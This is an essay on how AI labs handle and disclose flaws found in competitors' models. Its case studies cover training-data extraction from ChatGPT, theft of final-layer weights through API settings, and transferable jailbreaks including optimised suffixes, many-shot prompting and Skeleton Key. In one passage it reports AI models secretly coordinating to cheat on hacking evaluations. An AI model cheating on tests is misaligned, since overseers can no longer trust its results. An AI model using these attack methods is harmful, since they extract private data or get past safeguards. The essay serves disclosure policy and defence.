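# What an AI lab should do when its research exposes a flaw in a rival's model

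## What a flaw in a model is and how disclosure works

AI companies run competitors' models through their own safety tests, build products on them, and work with academics who look for weaknesses in any available model. Sometimes this reveals a way to make a competitor's model do something dangerous, such as give usable help with a weapon or print private text from its training data. The researchers then have to decide whom to tell, when, and in how much detail. Software companies and the people who find security flaws in their products have argued over the same decision for decades, and most now follow roughly the same procedure. AI companies have borrowed it, though it only partly fits their products.

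The finder is the person or organisation that discovers the flaw. The affected developer is the company whose model has it. A deployer is a business that offers or uses another company's model in its own product or service, and it often sits between the developer and the public. Cloud companies that resell access to models are deployers too.

### Kinds of flaw

The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a team at Carnegie Mellon University that handles reports of security holes, defines a vulnerability as a set of conditions or behaviours that allows someone to violate a security policy, written or unwritten. *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (2021) carries that definition over to machine learning. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, which presents a common form for reporting problems in AI systems, widen it from security to safety and other unwanted effects, and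 use the word "flaw" for the result. A flaw, then, is any behaviour or condition of an AI system that allows a breach of its safety, security or usage rules. Nobody need have come to harm yet. Four kinds matter most between rival labs:

- A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. A universal jailbreak works across a wide range of harmful requests, not just one. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, mention one that drew help with cyberattacks out of GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's flagship model.
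- A leak gives away something the developer meant to keep. It may be text that the model memorised in training, or the model's weights, the numbers that training sets and that amount to the model itself. When The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, its evidence included Times articles that ChatGPT had reproduced word for word, as Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee recount in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (2024).
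- A backdoor is hidden behaviour, planted in training, that appears only when a particular trigger is present. Imagine a coding model that writes sound programs until a certain company's name appears in the request, and then slips in a security hole. Ordinary tests would miss it, because testers have no reason to type the trigger.
- Deceptive behaviour misleads the people who test or use the model. In the spring of 2026 a group of OpenAI models, facing questions meant to measure their hacking skills, swapped notes on a hidden message board about how to cheat. Staff did not notice for weeks, according to The Washington Post's *AI models are breaking out of their cages. Their creators are scrambling* (2026).

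The effect of publishing a flaw depends on what kind of flaw it is. Anyone can follow a published jailbreak, whereas a published account of a model cheating on tests mostly helps the people who rely on that model. Longpre and colleagues built a form that sorts reports along these lines from the start, based on whether the flaw has already caused harm and whether someone with bad intent could use it.

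### Coordinated disclosure

The US defence research agency DARPA set up CERT/CC in 1988, after the Morris worm spread across the early internet, as a focal point for internet users' security concerns (APRICOT, *The Beginning of the CERT Coordination Center*). It became the best-known example of a coordinator, a third party that passes a report of a flaw to every affected company and manages its publication. Under its October 2000 policy, CERT/CC forwarded each report to the affected companies as soon as practical and published it after 45 days, whether or not they had a fix (CERT/CC, 2000). It could publish sooner if the flaw was being actively attacked, or later if the fix required changes to a technical standard.

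Many people called this general approach "responsible disclosure", which rather implied that anyone who did otherwise was irresponsible. Microsoft's *Announcing Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2010) proposed the more neutral name that stuck. Coordinated disclosure means telling the affected developer privately first, then publishing after a fix or an agreed time. The order is:

1. The finder reports privately to the company, or to a coordinator that passes the report on.
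2. The company diagnoses the problem and prepares a tested fix or a workaround. Meanwhile everyone who knows of the flaw agrees not to publish it. That period is the embargo.
3. The details come out, ideally with advice for users that finder and company have agreed on.

Microsoft allowed one exception. If attackers are already using the flaw, it can be right to publish earlier and focus on how customers can protect themselves.

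In practice, the steps of disclosure repeat. CERT/CC's *Why We Wrote This Guide* describes a finder who keeps asking what to do with the information and who else should have it, until the answers are "nothing" and "no one". This process can end quickly for a software bug with one vendor, but a flaw in a widely used AI model may concern the developer, its deployers, other developers whose models behave the same way, and possibly a government.

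### Publishing everything, or nothing

Coordinated disclosure is a compromise between two older positions. Supporters of full disclosure want all the details made public, sometimes without warning the company first. Their main forum was Bugtraq, a mailing list that opened in 1993. Rauch (1999), in *The Future of Vulnerability Disclosure?*, argued that private reporting rests on the false assumption that the honest finder discovered the flaw first. Attackers had often held a working exploit for months, sometimes years, before the company learned of the flaw, and in that case secrecy mainly keeps users from knowing about it.

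The better argument, though, is about incentives. A security hole hurts customers far more than the company that sold the software, so the company will put off paying for a fix until the hole embarrasses it publicly. Schneier, in *Full Disclosure of Security Vulnerabilities a 'Damned Good Idea'*, recalled that companies ignored private reports, then dismissed vague public warnings as theoretical, and started fixing things only when researchers published the details. On this view, coordinated disclosure works only because the finder could still publish. Schneier was arguing from experience, with little data, but CERT/CC's fixed deadline builds the threat of publication into the procedure.

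Silence has a more careful defence than one might expect. Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, set the choice out as a small decision problem. Let C_pub be the harm from attacks once everyone knows of the flaw, C_priv the extra harm while only a few attackers know of it, and p the probability that an attacker finds it independently. Disclosure costs C_pub for certain. Silence costs nothing unless an attacker rediscovers the flaw, in which case it costs both. Disclosure therefore reduces expected harm only if

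p × (C_priv + C_pub) > C_pub

If secret attacks would do a quarter as much harm as public ones, p must exceed 80% for disclosure to do more good than harm. Even if they would do equal harm, p must exceed 50%. Rescorla also could not rule out from the data that holes in a given piece of software are discovered at a constant rate, which would mean that years of finding and fixing them had not made it noticeably safer.

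How far this carries over to AI depends mostly on C_pub. In Rescorla's model, C_pub is large because the fix is released with the announcement and many users take months to install it. A developer that runs its model on its own servers can change it for everyone at once. If the change works and is made before anyone publishes the flaw, C_pub falls towards zero, and even a small chance of rediscovery justifies a private report. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the parameters and the developer cannot recall or patch existing copies, so the argument for keeping at least the method quiet is much stronger.

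Rediscovery also looks likely for jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite research by one of them that found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple, already public techniques. Attackers can presumably do the same. But the result also supports Rescorla's other point, since fixing one jailbreak among many changes little. A report that lets the developer block a whole family of attacks is far more useful than one that contains a single working prompt.

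CERT/CC's *Disclosure Choices* describes limited disclosure, in which the finder tells the public enough to protect itself but withholds working attack code and other technical specifics. Earlier research cited by Rescorla found relatively few break-ins when only a description of a flaw was available, and a sharp rise once tools to exploit it appeared. CERT/CC refused to distribute exploits because, in its experience, they helped few people and harmed many. For a jailbreak, limited disclosure would mean describing the technique in general terms and leaving out the prompts.

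### Where models differ from software

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) explains why disclosing software flaws tends to help defenders. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the problem entirely and spreads easily, and attackers would probably have found the flaw anyway. The paper is about publishing AI research that people could misuse, a broader subject than flaws in particular models, but these are the right conditions to check when a model has a flaw. The paper compares software with master-key systems for buildings. In 2003 a researcher published a way to derive the master key from an ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the locks.

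Models often fail these conditions, starting with whether anyone can confirm that the flaw exists. A security hole is present every time a program runs, but a model may refuse a request nine times and comply on the tenth. Cattell and colleagues point out that models lack distinct exploited and unexploited states. Users also expect some mistakes, so a report that a spam filter missed one message isn't useful, but a report of an easy, repeatable way around the filter is. A finder therefore needs a success rate over many attempts and a record of which version of the model it tested. Even then, outsiders may be unable to reproduce the finding, because developers can update a hosted model without users noticing.

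Cattell and colleagues list retraining the model, changing its architecture and redefining its purpose as possible fixes, none of which resembles patching a few lines of code. A quicker option is a safety classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers and blocks harmful ones, but it can miss rephrased requests and block innocent ones. Google says fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block an entire class of jailbreaks from a few examples. Both could be right if blocking a known technique is quick but removing the underlying weakness is slow. This complicates an embargo that is supposed to end "when the flaw is fixed". CERT/CC's *Common Challenges in Vulnerability Analysis and Response* notes that with AI it is not always clear what fixing a vulnerability would mean.

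A single attack can also affect many companies, because attacks built on one model tend to work on others. This tendency, called transfer, leaves the finder with no obvious company to notify. CERT/CC faced this problem when it issued a notice about classifiers trained by gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a model in many small steps. An attacker could make any of these classifiers misclassify an input, and no single vendor could repair them all. The finder also cannot count on the first company notified to warn the rest. Longpre and colleagues surveyed twelve reporting systems and found little evidence that AI developers share reports with competitors, even where their models plausibly have the same weakness. Constantin (2026) reports in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* that in 2026 four labs learned of what the testing firm Irregular called one issue,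 and each disclosed it separately. Customers also reach the same model through a website, a programming interface or another company's product, so a finder who names only the model has not told the developer where to look.

Whether something counts as a flaw can depend on policy. Everyone agrees that a program should not hand over its users' passwords, but companies have different rules, some of them unwritten, about whether a chatbot should explain how a particular toxin works. Cattell and colleagues define a flaw in relation to the model's stated purpose and scope, so a developer that states little has few flaws by that measure. The definition in *FLARE-AI* also covers implicit policies, which includes more problems but leaves more room for dispute. *FLARE-AI* accepts that deciding what is reportable involves choices about how AI ought to behave. Using Facebook's content moderation as an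 example, Cattell and colleagues describe outsiders who write damning reports about ordinary errors, and companies that reject valid reports on statistical grounds nobody else can check. Cattell and colleagues propose that an independent panel decide such cases.

### When the finder is a competitor

A rival lab sells to the same customers as the affected developer and may gain from its embarrassment. A similar dispute arose between software companies in January 2015, when Google published a flaw in Windows two days before Microsoft's planned fix, although Microsoft had asked it to wait. Google was keeping to a deadline it had announced in advance, but Microsoft's Chris Betz still said the decision felt "less like principles and more like a 'gotcha'", according to eWeek's *Microsoft Blasts Google's Handling of Windows 8.1 Flaw Disclosure*. Microsoft had its own reasons to criticize the decision,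 but the episode suggests that a standing rule won't by itself protect a competitor from suspicion.

Transfer makes the conflict worse, because the finder's own model may have the same flaw. The finder can then fix its own model first and publish the rival's flaw while the rival is still exposed. Or it can keep quiet about both, since a report would show a competitor where the finder's model is weak. The affected developer also has a financial interest in how serious the flaw is judged to be. Labs like to boast that their models withstand outside testing, so they have a reason to understate a successful attack, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue.

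Shevlane and Dafoe suggest a useful test for anyone deciding whether to publish, which is to ask what decision you would want the whole field to adopt. For rival labs this is close to self-interest, since a lab that finds a flaw this year may well have one found in its own model next year. A coordinator such as CERT/CC can also help. It now takes reports of AI flaws through FLARE-AI and, where its experts think it warranted, arranges disclosure with the affected companies, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU researchers help close a critical security gap across AI platforms*. CERT/CC's policy in 2000 already let finders ask it to withhold their names from the vendor.

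A lab that finds a flaw in a rival's model will find it hard to look disinterested. If it publishes, people may take the paper for marketing. If it says nothing and the flaw later causes harm, people will ask why it left the public exposed. If it reports the flaw privately, the developer may ask how it got its results, because probing a model for harmful output usually breaks the developer's usage policy. Some developers offer a safe harbour, a promise not to punish or sue researchers who test their systems in good faith, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave warn that such promises may not clearly cover jailbreaks. If the lab goes to the government, it may appear to be trying to get a competitor's product shut down. That suspicion became much more plausible in 2026, when the US government cut off access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 within days of its launch over an alleged jailbreak.

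## Google researchers extract data and weights from OpenAI's models, 2023 to 2024

Two earlier disclosures between rival labs went more smoothly. In 2023 a team drawn mostly from Google DeepMind got ChatGPT to output text memorised in training. Within months, many of the same people extracted one layer of weights from OpenAI's models using ordinary queries. Both times the researchers told OpenAI privately and waited about 90 days, and OpenAI changed its service before they published. The second disclosure worked better than the first, mostly because the flaw was easier to fix.

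### ChatGPT's training data

A language model learns by predicting text and ends up storing some of that text word for word. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) studied how much of it an outsider could extract. They counted a passage only if someone without access to the training data could make the model reproduce at least 50 consecutive tokens exactly (a token is a word or a piece of one). They had found no accidental overlap longer than 25 tokens between recent news articles and older training sets, and cautiously doubled that figure to set the threshold.

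By this measure, ChatGPT at first seemed to reveal very little of its training data. The team gave random snippets of text to gpt-3.5-turbo, the version of ChatGPT they studied, and only 0.02% of the tokens it returned were part of a copied passage. The figure for gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, a related OpenAI model without the conversational training, was 0.85%. The gap made it look as if conversational training had also stopped ChatGPT from reciting.

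On 11 July 2023 Milad Nasr, who was working on an unrelated paper, noticed that a certain kind of repetitive instruction made ChatGPT repeat itself for a while, then drop its chat behaviour and produce text like that of ordinary web pages. Much of this text was nonsense, but some of it was training data. The team suspects that the repetition affects the model in the same way as the marker that separates documents in training, so the model starts a new document regardless of the prompt. In this state ChatGPT emitted training data about 150 times as often as in normal use.

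OpenAI keeps its training data secret, so the team searched for the model's outputs in nine terabytes of web text assembled from public datasets. Queries costing $200 yielded more than 10,000 distinct matching passages, the longest over 4,000 characters. They included whole poems, paragraphs from novels, computer code, a bitcoin address and the personal details of dozens of people. The team also checked 15,000 outputs for personal information and found that 16.9% contained some that the model had memorised.

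These counts are probably too low. When the researchers searched the web by hand for 494 of the outputs, they found 150, but they had matched only 70 against their own dataset. They estimated that an attacker with more money could recover about a gigabyte of training data. This estimate is much rougher because it assumes that ChatGPT would keep producing new passages at the rate a smaller open model did.

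The team's own account, *Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT*, gives the dates. On 31 July, the researchers matched ChatGPT's output against a public dataset and realized that it contained training data. They sent OpenAI a draft of the paper on 30 August, discussed the attack with it, and published on 28 November, 90 days after sending the draft. They also sent drafts to the makers of the open models in the study, from which simpler attacks had extracted training data.

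The month between understanding the flaw and reporting it is the weakest part of this timeline. A short private warning on 1 August would have taken the researchers little effort. It would have been useful because several other people independently came across the same odd behaviour in early August, and at least one posted about it publicly. They didn't realise that the strange text was training data, but a single search would have shown them.

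The team published almost everything about the method, including the working instruction, a full transcript and the 100 longest passages recovered. That was reasonable only if OpenAI had fixed the flaw, and the evidence on this is mixed. Nasr and colleagues thanked OpenAI for helping to mitigate the problem and wrote that publishing was now safe. ChatGPT refused the instruction when a reporter tried it for 404 Media's *Google researchers attack convinces ChatGPT to reveal its training data*. But OpenAI had made no public statement on the finding, according to CPO Magazine, so outsiders could not tell how far the change went. A reporter for The Decoder's *Research team exploits ChatGPT vulnerability to extract training data* could still trigger the behaviour through Microsoft's Azure cloud, which resells OpenAI's models. The researchers' disclosure statements name OpenAI and the makers of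 the open models, but not Microsoft. Regardless of who should have told Microsoft, its customers were using an exposed model on the day the instructions became public.

OpenAI's change also left the underlying problem in place, as the researchers pointed out. They distinguish an exploit, meaning a particular attack, from the vulnerability that makes it possible. A filter against endless repetition stops the exploit but doesn't fix the vulnerability, which is that the model has memorised a lot of text and can be made to abandon its chat behaviour.

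The researchers took the 1,000 longest passages that ChatGPT had leaked, gave a model all but the last 50 tokens of each, and checked whether it could finish the passage. ChatGPT did so in 3.5% of cases, and the less conversational gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct did so in 75%. Both models had evidently stored the same text, which chat training had hidden in ChatGPT but not removed, so a different attack might bring it out again. Ninety days was long enough to block one route to the data, but removing the data would presumably have required retraining the model.

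### How a model's answers reveal its size

The second flaw was in the API, the interface through which customers' software sends requests to a model. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) showed in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* that the API revealed exact information about the model.

To choose its next token, a language model gives a score to every token in its vocabulary. GPT-4's vocabulary has about 100,000 tokens, so each step produces about 100,000 scores. Just before that step, however, the model holds everything it has worked out in a much shorter list of numbers, typically a few thousand. The length of this list is the hidden dimension, h. The final layer is a table of weights, W, with a row for each token and a column for each hidden number, and it turns the short list into the long one:

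scores = W × hidden state

Since all the scores come from only h numbers, they can't vary freely. Take a tiny model with a vocabulary of five words and a hidden dimension of 2. Suppose its final layer gives the words "cat", "dog", "sat", "ran" and "the" the weights (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1), (2, 1) and (1, −1). An outsider sees none of this. The outsider sends three prompts, which happen to produce the hidden states (1, 2), (3, 1) and (5, 0), and gets back these scores:

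| | cat | dog | sat | ran | the |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | −1 |
| Prompt 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 7 | 2 |
| Prompt 3 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 10 | 5 |

The third row is twice the second minus the first, in every column. Any further prompt would add a row that is also a mixture of the first two. The rank of the table is the size of the largest set of rows in which none is a mixture of the others. Here it stays at 2 however many prompts the outsider sends, so the hidden dimension must be 2.

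The attack on a real model works the same way. The researchers collected more than h sets of scores and looked for the point where the rank stops growing. Rounding errors obscure that point, so they looked for a sudden drop in the singular values, which measure how much each further independent direction contributes to the data. They first tested this on open models whose sizes they knew. For Pythia 1.4B, with a hidden dimension of 2,048, the drop came at 2,047. In five of six such tests, the result was exact or off by one. The exception was the small version of GPT-2, which nominally has 768 dimensions. The attack gave 757, and the team found that the model effectively uses only that many.

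The outsider can also recover most of the final layer from the same scores. In the toy example, the outsider learns which two-dimensional plane contains all the rows, but not which pair of axes the developer used to describe it. The result is W multiplied by an unknown h × h matrix.

No commercial API that the team knew of returned the scores for every token. OpenAI's API reported log-probabilities (the logarithms of the model's probabilities) for the five most likely tokens. Its logit bias setting also let customers raise or lower the scores of chosen tokens, for instance to keep a model to a fixed set of answers. Each feature was fairly harmless alone, but with both, the researchers could raise a few obscure tokens at a time into the top five, read their values and subtract the boost, until they had scores for the whole vocabulary.

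They ran the attack on five OpenAI models:

| Model | Hidden dimension | Cost of finding it | Cost of copying the final layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| Babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| Babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| GPT-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five dimensions were exactly right. The team copied the final layer only from Ada and Babbage, to keep the other three models' weights secure, so the figures for copying that layer from the others are estimates.

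The stolen layer was a small part of each model, and Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical use for it and no obvious way to reach the layers beneath. The hidden dimension is of more commercial interest because it helps competitors estimate a model's size. *Inferring the model dimension of API protected LLMs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives the rule of thumb that a standard model's parameter count is roughly ten times the number of layers times the square of the hidden dimension. At a dimension of 4,096, each layer would hold about 170 million parameters, so a competitor would need to guess only the number of layers.

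### Permission, notice and publication

The team's web post, also called *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), recounts the disclosure. The researchers had the basic idea in 2020 but saw no use for it until October 2023, when they realised that it would work on commercial APIs. They built a working version in November. They asked for and received OpenAI's permission before extracting any weights from its models. This avoided a dispute over OpenAI's usage policy and let OpenAI check the results against the true values, so nobody had to argue later about whether the attack worked.

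In December the researchers notified every service they knew to be vulnerable. They also notified several popular services that were not vulnerable, in case a variant of the attack worked on them. Anthropic's API, for example, had never offered logit bias, so this version of the attack would not work on it.

The researchers then gave the companies 90 days to act before publication. Google changed its API at the end of that period, and OpenAI followed on 3 March 2024. The paper came out the same month. It's hard to tell whether the companies needed the full 90 days or acted because the deadline had arrived, but the timing is consistent with Schneier's view that companies fix things when publication is near.

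OpenAI's customers seem to have found out about the change when their software stopped working as before. In *Logit_bias does not work now*, a thread on the company's developer forum, a user worked out that since 3 March logit bias still steered the model's choices but no longer affected the log-probabilities it reported. The user had relied on the old behaviour to track particular tokens and asked for a workaround. Someone replying in another thread, *Logit_bias not working as expected*, explained that the feature had let researchers work out model parameters. OpenAI could hardly have explained the change during the embargo without revealing the flaw, but it could presumably have told customers that the change was happening.

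The researchers published their full method but withheld the dimensions of the two GPT-3.5 models at OpenAI's request. They published the dimensions of the other three because OpenAI had since retired those models. After OpenAI confirmed the results, the researchers deleted all the data they had taken.

Nine of the fourteen authors gave Google DeepMind as their affiliation and one, Eric Wallace, gave OpenAI, so this was not simply one lab probing another. The ChatGPT paper had ten authors, seven of them at Google DeepMind, and Wallace was then at UC Berkeley. Google's own PaLM 2 model had the same flaw, so Google had an interest in the team handling the disclosure in a way it could accept as an affected developer.

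Even so, every production model in the results belongs to OpenAI. According to the paper, the researchers could get advance permission to attack only these models, which implies that they had no such permission for Google's PaLM 2. As a result, the paper gave the sizes of three OpenAI models but no Google models. OpenAI had agreed to this and one of its employees was a co-author, so it had little reason to complain. A lab that publishes only its rival's numbers without such consent should expect a worse reception.

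### Why the fix was easier this time

Unlike many jailbreaks, the flaw depended on one combination of API settings, which the companies could change without retraining anything. OpenAI had already made a similar change in 2023, when it stopped customers from combining log-probabilities with another option. The new restrictions sharply reduced what Rescorla calls C_pub, the harm from publication.

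The fix was still only partial. Carlini and colleagues estimated that the attack was about ten times cheaper with both features than without, and their paper describes slower versions that need no log-probabilities. They considered stronger defences, but each had a drawback. Removing logit bias would break legitimate uses, and adding noise to the scores could make the model less useful. A developer could also pad the final layer with fake dimensions, so that an attacker would measure the wrong size. Google and OpenAI chose to make the attack more expensive. That is good enough when an attacker can gain only one layer of a model, but it would be much less reassuring for a flaw that gave usable help with a weapon, because an attacker may need to succeed only once.

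### Would attackers have found it anyway?

The Google-led team defends publication partly on the ground that the flaw exists whether or not anyone reports it, and that attackers were likely to discover it too. As evidence, the team had *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2024), which described essentially the same attack that same month. The three researchers, all at the University of Southern California, estimated the hidden dimension of gpt-3.5-turbo at about 4,096, for less than $1,000. OpenAI had just asked the Google-led team to withhold this kind of number. Withholding it therefore gained OpenAI less than two weeks of secrecy, although the published figure was an outside estimate and OpenAI had confirmed the withheld ones.

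Finlayson and colleagues also doubted that this was a flaw. Each model's scores lie in a different space, so that space works as a signature. Customers could use it to check which model a company was serving them, or to detect an unannounced update. On this view the leak is useful, and developers should think hard before closing it. OpenAI and Google preferred secrecy. That was their decision to make, but coordinated disclosure tends to leave such decisions to the company with the most to hide, before its customers know there is anything to discuss.

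The simultaneous discovery is good evidence that a capable attacker could have found the method, but weaker evidence that one would have. Both groups were academic or industrial researchers building on the same published work, which had described the bottleneck in the final layer in 2018 and a way of recovering full scores from restricted APIs in 2023. People who read the same papers often have the same idea at about the same time. The Google-led team also had its version for three years before seeing what it could be used for.

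The ChatGPT case, if anything, suggests that rediscovery was unlikely. Largely the same researchers guessed that people had spent over a billion hours with ChatGPT, and as far as they knew, nobody had noticed how readily it could emit training data. The people who stumbled on the repetition trick in August 2023 didn't recognise it as an exploit. So the chance of rediscovery can differ a lot between two flaws in the same company's products, even when much the same team finds both.

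This uncertainty is not very important for the model-stealing attack, because once the companies had changed their APIs, publishing did little harm even if no attacker would ever have found the method. A better reason to publish was that other companies needed to know about the attack. Anthropic had escaped it only because it didn't offer one seemingly harmless setting, and without the paper a new developer might have added that setting without knowing what it revealed.

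Researchers who found a larger leak in 2026 followed much the same practice. Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues (2026), in *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*, could read the step-by-step reasoning that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google try to hide from users. Before publishing in August, they gave full details to the affected developers, to Microsoft and to Hugging Face (a site that hosts models and datasets), and deleted the passwords and personal data they had recovered. In their disclosure statement, they don't say how long they waited, but they report that the same attacks stopped working after the developers received the details. A researcher named Green had reported the underlying weakness in May and said the developers acknowledged no security implications. Microsoft's cloud lagged behind, as it had in 2023. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*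 (2026), a paper from September, found the hole still open on Azure.

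## Jailbreaks that work on many developers' models

A jailbreak that works on many companies' models is harder to deal with than the leak in OpenAI's and Google's APIs, most of which the two companies could close by changing a few settings. The lab that finds such a jailbreak often discovers it on its own model or an open-weight one, then learns that several competitors have the same problem. Nobody may know how to fix it properly, so an embargo that lasts until the flaw is fixed could last forever. The lab therefore has to decide how much to publish while the models are still exposed.

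### An attack built on open models

Until 2023 people mostly wrote jailbreaks by hand. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) automated the process in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. Their program adds a string of mostly meaningless text to a harmful request, then changes the string one token at a time to make the model more likely to begin its answer by agreeing, because a model that begins that way usually goes on to comply. The program needs the model's weights to work out which changes are worth trying, so the team ran it on two small open-weight models, Vicuna and Guanaco. They optimised each string against 25 harmful requests at once so that it would also work on requests outside that set.

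To attack commercial models, they simply reused the strings. They tried 388 new requests on each model, and these are the shares that succeeded:

| Model | No attack | One string | Any of several strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 47.4% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 29.1% | 46.9% |
| Claude 1 | 0% | 37.6% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 | 0% | 1.8% | 2.1% |
| PaLM 2 | 0% | 36.1% | 66.0% |

The figures for PaLM 2, Google's model, somewhat overstate the attack's success, because the team checked eight answers to each request and counted the attack as successful if any one of them was. GPT-3.5 may have done worst because Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's answers and so came to resemble it. If so, a finder who breaks a model trained on a competitor's outputs has good reason to test the competitor's model too.

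The strings rarely worked on Claude 2 by themselves, but the team got harmful content out of it by playing a simple word game before using a string. They suspected that a filter in Claude's chat interface, missing from its API, explained part of the low score. A finder who looked only at the scores might have wrongly decided that Anthropic didn't need a warning.

The team warned Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta shortly before publishing. Metz (2023) reported in The New York Times that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI learned of the methods earlier in the same week that the paper came out. Two of the paper's six authors, Nicholas Carlini and Milad Nasr of Google DeepMind, were also on the team that later that year gave OpenAI 90 days to deal with ChatGPT's leaking of training data. The short notice can be defended. A few days were enough to block particular strings, and three months would probably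 not have produced a general defence, since researchers had spent nearly a decade failing to stop similar attacks on image recognition.

The researchers released the paper, the code and some of the strings. According to Metz, they held back other strings to limit misuse, but this can't have achieved much, because anyone with the code could generate more. On the project's web page, Zou and colleagues defended full publication, arguing that the method was simple, that similar ones had already appeared, and that any dedicated team would eventually discover it. Handwritten jailbreaks were also circulating widely, so they expected releasing theirs to do little extra harm. In the slides for a talk, *Adversarial Attacks on Aligned LLMs*, Wang, Zou and colleagues said that a chatbot that says mean things isn't very harmful, but that autonomous agents built on the same models would be "pretty scary",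 and that they wanted to raise the alarm before companies built them.

The team's argument relies on attackers eventually finding the method, but the evidence is mixed on how easily they would have done so. Carlini, Nasr and others, who were among the best in the world at this work, had reported earlier in 2023 that they could not get reliable attacks out of automatic search. But when the team tested an older published method, AutoPrompt, it did about as well as the new one on Vicuna. On Llama 2, Meta's better-defended open model, a single AutoPrompt string worked on 35% of new requests, compared with 84% for a single string from the new method. So attackers already had most of what they needed against weak models, but the paper gave them a real advance against stronger ones.

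The companies blocked the published strings, but Knight (2023) reported in WIRED that they had not worked out how to block such attacks more generally. Zico Kolter, a co-author, sent the magazine new strings that worked on both ChatGPT and Google's Bard, and said the team had thousands.

### Many-shot jailbreaking and Skeleton Key

In April 2024 Anthropic published *Many-shot jailbreaking*, which describes an attack that worked on its own models and its competitors'. The attacker fills a long prompt with invented examples of an assistant answering harmful questions, then asks a real one. A few examples have no effect, but with a large number (Anthropic tested up to 256), the model starts to follow the pattern and answers despite its safety training. The attack had only recently become practical, because the amount of text that models could take in at once had grown from a long essay to several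 novels in about a year.

Anil and colleagues, in *Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2024), the full paper, found that the attack's effectiveness follows a power law up to hundreds of examples. Roughly,

resistance ≈ C × n^(−α)

where n is the number of examples, C and α are constants for a given model and task, and "resistance" is a score that falls as harmful answers become more likely. If α were 0.5, for instance, four times as many examples would halve the resistance. Harmless tasks follow the same kind of curve, because a model gets better at almost anything when the prompt contains more examples of it. The jailbreak thus seems to exploit an ability that customers want, and larger models, which tend to learn better from examples, were often easier to break.

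The flaw was hard to fix. When Anthropic trained a model to refuse prompts that looked like the attack, an attacker needed more examples but eventually got through. Limiting prompt length would have stopped the attack completely, but people would have lost the long prompts they were paying for. Screening and altering prompts before they reached the model worked much better, and in one case cut the attack's success rate from 61% to 2%. An attacker who can try many times may still succeed at that rate.

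Anthropic briefed other AI developers before publishing, and by then had some defences on its own systems. It gave no dates for the briefings, so it's hard to say whether its competitors had time to catch up. It offered four reasons for going public:

- More researchers working on the problem would find a fix sooner.
- It had already shared the details in confidence with many academics and competitors, and wanted developers to share such findings openly as a habit.
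- The attack was simple enough that others would probably discover it soon, if they hadn't already.
- Models were not yet dangerous enough for a jailbreak to cause a catastrophe, so this was the time to practise.

The last reason was temporary, as Anthropic more or less acknowledged by adding that future models might be that dangerous. The other reasons depend much less on how capable the models are.

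Microsoft handled a third technique in a similar way in June 2024. Microsoft's *Mitigating Skeleton Key, a new type of generative AI jailbreak technique* describes a short exchange that gets a model to give dangerous answers with a warning instead of refusing. In tests that April and May, the technique worked on seven models from Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Meta, Mistral and OpenAI. Microsoft told the affected companies before publishing, updated its own Copilot assistants, and set up filters for the models it manages on its Azure cloud.

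Microsoft was unusually well placed to respond because it deployed some of its competitors' models and could protect those itself. It also advised customers on filtering and monitoring, which Zou and colleagues could not do in the same way because they ran no service. But Microsoft also printed an example of the attack and added the technique to PyRIT, its free testing tool, which helps attackers as well as small companies checking their own products.

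### Did publication help?

Supporters of open publication argue that it lets others reproduce a result, build defences and hold companies to account. Opponents argue that it gives attackers instructions that may keep working for years if the flaw has no full fix. Both sides can cite events that followed these papers.

Publishing the method openly helped most with reproduction. *Stronger Universal and Transfer Attacks by Suppressing Refusals* describes Zou and colleagues' method as one of the most popular automated jailbreaks. It also corrects the original study on an important point, finding that a string optimised on a single model and a single request already tends to work on others. Training on several models and many requests was apparently less necessary than it had seemed, which makes the attack easier to carry out than developers might have assumed. Outsiders could hardly have discovered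 this without access to the method. The original team made reproduction easier still by releasing a faster version of its code in August 2024, a release recorded in ecosyste.ms' *LLM Attacks*.

The effect on defences is harder to judge. Blocking the published strings was close to useless, and Anthropic developed the most successful defence against many-shot jailbreaking before it published the attack. However, developers can test their models against a public stock of old jailbreaks. In 2026, 0DIN, which pays researchers for reports of AI flaws, ran its catalogue of known jailbreaks against three of Anthropic's models. According to 0DIN's *One jailbreak made headlines we already had 11*, 130 worked on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5. The Fable 5 figure is a minimum, because 0DIN lost access to the model before it finished testing. These numbers fit the claim that exposure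 leads to better defences, but Anthropic has many other ways to learn about jailbreaks, and some of the fall may come from better training in general.

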